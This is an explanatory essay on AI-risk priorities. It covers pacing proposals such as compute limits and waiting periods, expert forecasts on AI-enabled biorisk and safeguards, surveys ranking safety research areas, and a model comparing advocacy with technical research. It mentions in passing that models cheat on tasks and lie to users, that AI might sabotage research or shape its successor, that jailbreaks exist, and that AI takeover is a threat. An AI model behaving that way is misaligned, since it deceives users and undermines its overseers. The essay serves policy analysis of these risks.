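A simulation can get the dates wrong and still be useful for estimating delays, since a delay is the difference between two runs and many errors affect both. But an error about how strongly AI speeds up AI research would not cancel out, because a waiting period works only by weakening that effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, assumes that algorithms improve through experiments whose only input is compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, but a waiting period would cause no delay because it doesn't affect compute. The paper acknowledges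 that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

### Limits on compute

About a week after the employees' statement, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to devote all their compute to serving outside customers. Companies then couldn't train frontier models, though they might stockpile training data before the pause and would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

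The second option would require a company to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. The large share for customers lets companies keep earning revenue. Companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, so that they couldn't use customers' work to improve their models. Auditors with wide access would check that they complied.

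The publication rule is there because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that has to publish its code and results gains little by disguising capabilities research as safety research, since it pays for the compute while its competitors share the benefits. However, a company may keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went on capabilities, and raising it once the rules work. It also assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, so the effective limit is nearer 10 per cent.

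Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent limit is looser than this, but would still gain about a year if it began in January 2027. In their example of how a company might report its compute use, capabilities research takes 64 per cent, so the limit would cut that share by a factor of more than four. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

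The third option is a much longer waiting period, under which companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project expects progress to be faster than under the compute floors at low levels of capability, and slower at high ones. The rule would also delay the moment when AI is able to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends, and the public would get to use new models before the company's own researchers did. It would matter most if takeoff is fast. In the toy calculation, a 60-day wait lengthens takeoff by 39 per cent if capability would otherwise double every 90 days, but by 71 per cent if it would double every 45. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate AI research should therefore expect the rule to change little, and would lose little by accepting it.

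How long the United States could keep up these measures depends partly on China. AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from US models and algorithms. So national rules could buy about a year before the government had to choose between speeding up again and losing the lead. An international agreement could buy more time, though people disagree about whether one is necessary.

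### From delay to risk

The fourth option is to regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. AI Futures Project uses an example to show how much slowing down might reduce the risk. At full speed, AI goes from automated coding to TED-AI in a year and a half, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each would be allowed a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. The numbers are illustrative, and the forecasters say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

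If the three companies' risks are independent, a risk of 1 per cent per company per month adds up to a total of 40 per cent after 17 months, slightly less than the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff. A total of 75 per cent over those 18 months works out at about 2.5 per cent per company per month. If the regime stretched takeoff to 30 months, a limit of 1 per cent would allow a total of 60 per cent, and keeping the total at 40 per cent would require a limit of just under 0.6 per cent. A fixed monthly limit therefore allows more total risk the longer takeoff lasts, and extra months help only if companies use them to make each month safer.

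Even a risk of 1 per cent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1 per cent a month works out to about 14,000 times that limit per hour.

The illustration also depends on assessors being able to measure such risks and on governments listening to them. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published on AI Futures Project's own blog, Westover argues that neither is likely yet. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Lifland prefers limits on compute for now. The 40 per cent estimate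 applies to a regime that works well, which the forecasters themselves don't expect if governments adopt it today.

Applying the illustration's average risk reduction per day to other delays assumes that a day is worth the same whenever it comes and whatever people do with it. If the regime uses the whole year of breathing space that AI Futures Project thinks the United States has, it removes 35 percentage points of risk in 12 months, or about 0.1 points a day. Anthropic's six-week delay would then avert 2,000 to 3,000 microdooms, the same as 120 to 180 careers at the previous section's rate of 16 each. The four weeks from a 14-day waiting period would avert about 27,000. If the assumption held, these figures would make pacing look far more effective than research.

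### Early months and late months

AI Futures Project thinks an extra month is worth much more close to superintelligence, when haste is more dangerous and the AI available to help with safety research and governance is better. A fixed limit on compute adds most of its time at fairly low levels of capability, when extra time is less useful. Even the nine-month rule does worse in this respect than a well-run limit on risk, which would slow companies down only when moving quickly is unsafe.

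Amodei similarly argues that it was unclear how anyone would have used the pause that campaigners called for in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models, by contrast, offer an almost endless supply of insight into how alignment goes wrong.

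*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that begins and ends before the critical period may leave people less time during that period, when they will need it, or at best no more. A pause also prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. The essay recommends restrictions that can be tightened or loosened, such as a limit that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

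One reason a slowdown can lose time later is what forecasters call an overhang. Companies may build up unused advantages during the slowdown, then use them all at once if the rules lapse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers could keep improving their algorithms under such a limit, so a company that broke it might return close to the original trend very quickly. Compute limits and waiting periods have the same weakness, because compute limits leave companies with spare chips they can switch back to capabilities research, and waiting periods leave them with better models ready for use. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst does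 more harm than the time gained did good, and the burst may never come if governments lift the limits gradually or not at all.

There are also good reasons not to wait for the most valuable months. Nobody can be sure when they have arrived, and a government that plans to act later may change its mind. Westover compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. US companies can't yet protect their models from other states' intelligence services, so racing ahead might hand China more capable systems. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the US lead. Acting early also sets a precedent and gives officials practice. When AI Futures Project first published its options, some members thought that starting aggressive pacing at once was clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly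 good. By November, expecting SAR in 2027, they were calling it "incredibly urgent".

How companies use the extra time matters at least as much as when they get it. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two depend on developers spending it on alignment. The compute floors require a quarter of all compute to go to published safety research, but a plain waiting period has no such requirement. Companies could spend its 60 days testing the new model or preparing to use it the moment the wait ends, and the simulation would show the same delay either way.

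### How much slowing would be enough?

Amodei wants to slow AI progress without halting it, because he thinks a pause is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would hold back AI's benefits. But on the available estimates, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that his essay initially proposes would produce less than half of even the shorter delay he has in mind. Of the measures in the table, only the compute limit would delay progress by a year. The proposed law would let an agency extend the waiting period substantially, so Amodei's approach could in principle produce a longer delay.

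Lifland agrees that several of the proposals are good but rejects the larger plan. He thinks it will take more than a year or two to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the safety research. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he thinks US companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

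Amodei's proposals rest on the belief that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and agrees with it only in part. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems and that careless developers can make things worse. But Anthropic tries to stay near the front of the race to build advanced AI so that other companies copy its safety practices, and this also encourages them to race. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the added racing. The two agree, though, that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

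Häggström objects most strongly to how small Anthropic's offer is. If there are six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which the company can no longer stop it, and no progress happens during each 14-day wait, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half of that, because research would continue with the previous model during each wait. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second essay, 85 seemed more accurate to him, and he says the driver should stop the car in either case.

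Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer waiting period unless its competitors have to do the same. In Häggström's view, anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. But if Anthropic stopped alone, the direct delay would last at most as long as its rivals took to catch up, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. A lone stop would buy much more time only if it persuaded other companies or governments to act, which is why raising awareness is part of the position Häggström supports, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

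## What do experts say would reduce the risk most?

Some researchers estimate how much a measure would help by describing it to experts and asking how likely a disaster would be with and without it.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did this for epidemics. Together with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, they questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's answer was 0.3 per cent. On the supposition that AI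 had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25 per cent. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if two safeguards were also in place:

- AI companies would keep the weights of their frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.
- Major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen both their customers and the orders.

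On these medians, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk a year, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 89 per cent of the increase. The safeguards also brought the risk close to its baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI helped only a tenth of non-experts.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction, so a donor can't convert the figure into microdooms, but can still use it to estimate how much a campaign would reduce the risk of such an epidemic. Suppose that AI has an even chance of becoming this helpful by 2028, and that a campaign raises the chance of having both safeguards in place by 2 percentage points. The campaign would then lower that year's risk by 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.0085 percentage points, or about one chance in 12,000. The experts supply only the 0.85, so the donor has to estimate the other two numbers.

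The 0.85-point reduction also comes from both safeguards together, so a donor who can back only one cannot tell from it how much that one would achieve. If each safeguard blocked two thirds of the added risk on its own (an invented figure) and they worked independently, together they would block eight ninths, or 89 per cent. The first to be adopted would remove 0.63 points and the second only 0.21, although they were equally effective. How much a campaign for DNA screening reduced the risk would therefore depend on what AI companies had already done. In June 2026, life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials were still calling for screening to become mandatory, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

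### How the forecasters' other predictions turned out

The median expert also thought that the annual risk would rise to 1.5 per cent, five times the baseline, if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about fixing failed laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. They gave their answers between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reported, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team.

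If the experts meant their conditional forecast literally, they should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5 per cent. The institute planned to question them again. A later panel of different people gives a hint of what they might have said. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though the broader definition included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels may simply have differed, or people may react more strongly to a capability they imagine than to one they have lived with for a few months without seeing an epidemic.

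Parry and colleagues had a better test available, because the non-profit Active Site was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
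|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Specialists had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help people in the lab. On written biology problems, novices who could use models of about the same age did much better than novices who couldn't, so the models had useful knowledge, but it did not carry over into practical skill. Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least, though the groups were so small that this ranking could be due to chance.

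After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This matters for the safeguards because they can remove only the risk that AI adds. Parry and colleagues asked the panel to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with language models and 5 per cent without. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent, so AI would be adding about 0.4 points. Safeguards that removed 89 per cent of this would lower the annual risk by 0.36 points, less than half as much as before, even though they would work just as well. However, the trial used models from the middle of 2025, and later ones are much more capable.

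A forecaster can also estimate the risk from its parts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this only for attackers who act alone or in very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people able to carry out an attack by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. If AI could competently coach people in both laboratory work and planning, the model's estimate of annual risk would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent before any safeguards. Eleven reviewers put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

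These medians are close to those of the 2025 panel, partly because Righetti drew on its answers for some of the inputs, but the ranges around them are very wide. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the same 89 per cent cut in the added risk could lower the annual risk by more than ten percentage points or by about a tenth of one point. Whether one safeguard works 20 per cent better than another hardly matters when the size of the problem is this uncertain.

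### Forecasts for AI risks in general

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which participants answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could change their minds. Experts estimated how likely each risk within their expertise was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, first assuming that nobody took any further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

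| Risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI whose goals conflict with people's | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive racing | 17% | 7% | 58% |

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. This threshold is much lower than extinction, and a financial crash could meet it without killing anyone. The categories also overlap, so adding up the rows would not give a valid total.

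The experts evidently think that fairly cheap measures could remove about half of each of these risks, but a donor can't tell from their answers which measures would do so. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and they acknowledge that participants may have had different policies in mind. One expert might have been thinking of liability law and another of better tests before release, and both answers went into the same average.

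The larger reductions also don't show where effort would do the most good. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for them: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or risks that start higher may have further to fall. Only the first would be a reason to spend the next dollar there. If work is already under way, the next dollar might achieve less there than elsewhere.

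The participants also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk, where responsibility included having the skills and resources to do so. They rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators most responsible for nearly all the risks, and companies that supply computing power and data much less so. This is some evidence for focusing on AI companies and governments instead of users. It is only weak evidence against chip controls, since governments impose those.

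### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

An earlier exercise covered chip controls. In 2023 the online forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 forecasters and subject experts made predictions to help identify the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The forecast chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 per cent with policies on hardware and 68 per cent without them. An actor counted as at the forefront if it had trained a model with at least roughly a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative AI.

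Limits on chips are meant to keep down the number of leading developers, which is only an intermediate outcome. Having fewer could make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, but it could also concentrate power, which Saeri and colleagues' participants put among the gravest risks. The 17-point gap looks substantial, but an average of five or six people answered each question in the workshop, so one or two changing their minds could have moved the median noticeably. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". They are now mainly of historical interest, as an early attempt to quantify a policy's effect.

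Even with a larger panel, a conditional forecast might not isolate a policy's effect. It gives the probability of an outcome in the worlds where the policy exists, and those worlds may differ from the others in many ways besides the policy.

Suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be alarming or calm. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If it is alarming, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent without a chip law and 15 per cent with one. If it is calm, the risk is 4 per cent without the law and 3 per cent with it. The law therefore removes a quarter of the risk in either case. But governments respond to alarm, so the chance that they pass the law is 80 per cent if progress is alarming and 20 per cent if it is calm.

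A forecaster who learns only that the law has passed should conclude that progress is probably alarming, and put the risk at

0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 3 = 12.6 per cent.

A forecaster who learns that the law has failed should put it at

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 per cent.

Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who subtracts one from the other will think that the law adds 5.4 points of risk, when on average it removes 3.

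The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Countries that require DNA companies to screen their orders probably also have better disease surveillance and larger stocks of vaccine, because they take epidemics seriously. An expert who pictures such countries when giving the 0.4 per cent figure may be crediting the two safeguards with reductions in risk that come from these other measures. Williams and colleagues avoided part of the problem by holding AI's capability fixed in the scenarios with and without the safeguards. Researchers could avoid more of it by asking participants to imagine that a coin toss had decided whether the policy went ahead, so that the two scenarios would be identical up to the toss.

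### Why approval does not rank

Forecasts like these take a lot of work, and most surveys ask experts the easier question of which measures they favour. The problem is that experts may favour every measure on the list. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts whether companies trying to build human-level AI should do each of 50 things, such as letting outsiders audit their models, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that the respondents on average agreed with all 50 items. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the mean was 1.39, and even the least popular item, on notifying other AI companies, scored 0.4.

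Only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Participants could approve of one practice without giving up another. They gave about 45 ratings each in a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording also raised agreement, because it is easier to support "third-party audits" than a particular audit with a specific auditor and cost.

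The order of the scores is no better guide to leverage. Assessing risks before deployment scored 1.9, while avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which is closer to pacing, scored only 0.6. An expert might believe that avoiding jumps would reduce the risk far more and still rate it lower, because it would cost companies more or because its meaning is unclear. Leading companies already followed, or planned to follow, some of the 50 practices, so a campaign for one of these might change nothing, however strongly experts supported it. Employees of these companies agreed with the practices more strongly on average than academics did, perhaps because their companies had already adopted or planned some of them.

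### Asking what $10 million would buy

A survey for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy came closer to measuring leverage, because it asked what a set amount of extra funding would achieve. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance rating was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The tractability rating was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

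| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
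| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The numbers in brackets are a reason for caution. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all three answered "strongly agree". If one had answered "neutral", the area's product would have been 18.42 and it would have come sixth. Different people rated different areas, and those who work on an area may think well of it. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the answers were anonymous, and they advise readers to treat the results as directional.

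The scale hides large differences, because two areas can both score the maximum of 5 even if one would save ten times as many lives as the other. The top 15 areas all have products between 17 and 21.25, so the highest is 1.25 times the lowest, whereas 80,000 Hours wants a hundredfold difference between two problems before it is reasonably confident in their order.

The broad pattern is more robust than the rank of any individual area. Practical work on testing and monitoring models ranked high, and the theory of machine learning ranked low. All the areas about groups of interacting AI systems ranked in the top 30, more than a year before OpenAI's agents carried out the swarm attack that alarmed Amodei. The areas raters agreed on most were also about testing, monitoring or detection.

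A test lowers the risk only if a company or government acts on the dangers it finds. One respondent also worried that research on predicting new abilities, the top area, would help developers build more capable models, which could cancel out the research's benefits.

Some areas scored badly only because of the budget specified in the question. Respondents gave access control, which keeps outsiders and misbehaving models away from sensitive systems, 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think that this and several other areas of security need larger programmes lasting several years. A foundation with $500 million could reasonably rank the areas very differently from a donor with $1 million. Neither could use the list to compare research with legislation or chip controls, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left policy out.

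### Advocacy ahead of research

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees which fields most needed significantly more resources. Each could choose up to three from a list of 14 that included both research and policy. The organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent. Respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people.

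Respondents had only three choices, so they had to prioritize, which the 2023 survey had not required. Some attendees may have left out technical research because they thought it already had most of the money, not because they thought it useless. In their written contributions to the summit, attendees also broadly agreed that the field has a greater shortage of talented people than of funding. If they are right, the ranking may be a better guide for choosing a career than for deciding where to donate.

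In a separate question, the organisers asked whether the field should put more or less into reducing each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, slightly in favour of less. Attendees who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more on takeover risk, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. When people expect powerful AI thus affects which dangers they want to work on, as well as how they want to work on them. The strongest support, at 0.78, was for work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

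The first of two serious objections to the results was about who took part. One critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, recommended essays arguing for some of those ideas, and then polled those same people. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another critic named several schools of thought outside the group, including pause campaigners and machine learning academics, and wanted to hear from the strongest critics in each. One organiser accepted that there was some influence but thought it modest, since many attendees had considered these questions long before and had probably answered before reading the essays.

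The second objection is that the question about kinds of risk didn't explain the word "marginal". Some respondents may have assumed that the whole field would grow, and so voted for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another. A score of −0.14 may therefore average answers to two different questions. The choice of three fields is less affected, because everyone had to leave out most of the list.

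### Dickens's case for advocacy

Surveys seldom record why people rank one kind of work above another, but Dickens explains his rankings at length in a 2025 review for Rethink Priorities. The review covers 34 areas of work and lists 77 organisations. He ranks policy advocacy above both technical research and policy research, and his top projects on AI risk are talking to policymakers about extinction and drafting legislation.

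Dickens argues for advocacy mostly because it is neglected. Philanthropists pay for a good deal of technical research and AI companies pay for more, while much of the companies' policy spending goes toward opposing safety rules. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He thinks more policy research would be useful, but people already have some idea of what to regulate, and a consensus that takes ten or twenty years to reach may come too late. Research also achieves nothing until a company or government adopts its results.

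He also thinks advocacy is more tractable. Researchers are nowhere near knowing how to align a superintelligence, whereas AI regulation is popular with the public, and California came close to enacting a safety law before the governor vetoed it.

Dickens takes seriously the objection that rules in one country could hand the lead to reckless developers elsewhere, but he thinks international agreements could prevent this. He also considers whether advocacy might backfire. Some people he respects believe that it does so by default, though he says he doesn't understand why. He found in his own research that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. He infers that milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to do harm, though he has no direct evidence for this. He does think that telling people how important AI would be backfired by encouraging some of them to build it.

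This is a reasoned case, but the review didn't test it. Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad survey of the field. Dickens chose advocacy and the effects of AI on animals at the outset, then looked for good projects within those two subjects. He didn't examine technical projects in any depth, partly because other funders with more expertise already do. He had three months and no background in policy, and he says he made no serious attempt to measure how much money goes to each kind of work.

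Whether the next dollar should go to research or advocacy depends heavily on how much money each already gets and how much risk each could remove. The review's summary gives a quick estimate that putting safety ideas into practice, through drafting, advocacy and communication, gets less than a tenth as much money as research. If returns are logarithmic and both kinds of work could remove the same total risk, a field with a tenth of the money achieves ten times as much with its next dollar. If donors then tripled the money for advocacy, as Dickens advises, that advantage would fall to about three times. But if advocacy could remove only a tenth as much risk as research, the next dollar would achieve the same in either field at current funding.

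## Which assumptions change the ranking?

Dickens's case for advocacy assumes that advocacy and research reduce risk separately, so their effects add up. But each may depend on the other, since an alignment method protects nobody if companies don't use it, and a law requiring safe methods achieves little if none exist.

Let t be the chance that researchers find a technical solution in time, and g the chance that companies and governments apply it. Research raises t, while laws, chip controls and campaigns for company commitments mostly raise g. Suppose, to use invented figures, that t = 0.6 and g = 0.2. If safety requires both, its probability is

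t × g = 0.12.

Raising t by one percentage point then adds 0.2 points of safety. Raising g by one point adds 0.6, because application is the weaker of the two factors.

Alternatively, either might be enough. Researchers might find a solution so cheap and convenient that every company adopts it unprompted, or governments might stop companies from building dangerous AI even though nobody has a solution. (Here g is the chance that governments manage this.) Catastrophe then happens only if both efforts fail, so the probability of safety is

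1 − (1 − t)(1 − g) = 0.68.

Now a point on t adds 0.8 points of safety and a point on g adds only 0.4, so the same two estimates support opposite rankings in the two cases. Someone who thinks the cases are equally likely should value a point on either at 0.5.

The cost of a point also differs between t and g. If $1 million buys more than three times as many points on t as on g, research ranks higher whether safety requires both or only one. If it buys fewer than half as many, political work ranks higher in both cases. Between those two ratios, the ranking depends on which case holds.

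The effort needed to raise t or g by one percentage point probably depends on its current value. Forethought assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. On that assumption, effort on g achieves (1 − g)/(1 − t) times as much as equal effort on t if safety requires both, and g/t times as much if either is enough. In the table, a figure above 1 means that political work achieves more than the same effort spent on research, and a figure below 1 means it achieves less.

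| t | g | Safety requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Strategists rarely state their t and g, but they do disagree about five things that determine them.

### How soon dangerous AI arrives

If dangerous AI is close, work that takes years to produce results loses most of its value. Suppose a doctoral programme would take six years to produce useful research and a bill would take one year to pass. If there is a 20 per cent chance that dangerous AI is more than six years away, and a 90 per cent chance that it is more than one year away, the programme keeps 20 per cent of its value and the bill keeps 90 per cent. Company commitments and waiting periods can start within weeks of a decision, so they lose the least value.

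Government expertise is harder to rank. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments must start recruiting specialists, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers before the danger is obvious, because this work takes years. But if AI fully automates AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, much of that work will finish too late.

Some controls also weaken over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about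 4 × 10²³ five years later, less than half the limit. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer design behind current language models provided about two years' worth of these savings at once. The treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as chips.

Recent evidence mostly points to short timelines. According to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank), leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR is that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In August 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, still saw no acceleration in its own benchmarks, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters later concluded that AI was already speeding up its own progress. IFP notes that even full automation might only keep the present trend going, for instance if data runs short or if skill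 at problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to messier ones.

### How hard alignment is

Research does best when alignment is neither easy nor very hard. If alignment is easy, with t at 0.95, research can add little because the remaining danger is mostly that someone won't apply the solution. Political work then achieves 16 times as much as research if safety requires both. If alignment is very hard, with t at 0.05, and governments can keep people safe just by stopping development, political work achieves four times as much as research.

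Difficulty also determines how much delay is worth seeking. Suppose researchers have one year left before dangerous AI arrives. If they have a 50 per cent chance of finding a solution in any given year, two extra years raise t from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent, and further delay adds little. If their chance is only 5 per cent a year, two extra years raise t from 5 per cent to 14 per cent, and reaching 66 per cent takes twenty extra years. This largely explains why Amodei hopes for a year or two of delay, Lifland for many years and MIRI for decades if necessary.

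Scher and colleagues think alignment is hard partly because AI companies have failed at easier problems. Jailbreaks still work, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users, even though developers have tried to prevent all three. Some harder problems may appear only once AI is so capable that people cannot recover from a failure.

The main reason for optimism is that AI may do the safety research. IFP reports that Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time. The result is striking, but the problem had a measurable score, and nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence would be safe. Scher and colleagues add that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and that relying on stronger ones would be dangerous until those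 problems are solved.

Expert estimates of catastrophe don't settle the question, because they combine t and g. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. But a researcher who thinks alignment is easy and governments are hopeless could give the same figure as one who thinks the opposite.

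### Whether governments will act

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock thought a treaty against frontier AI development had no realistic chance in the near future, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist. The mood has changed somewhat since then. By September, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline doesn't commit either country to slow down, so it is weak evidence about the chance of a treaty.

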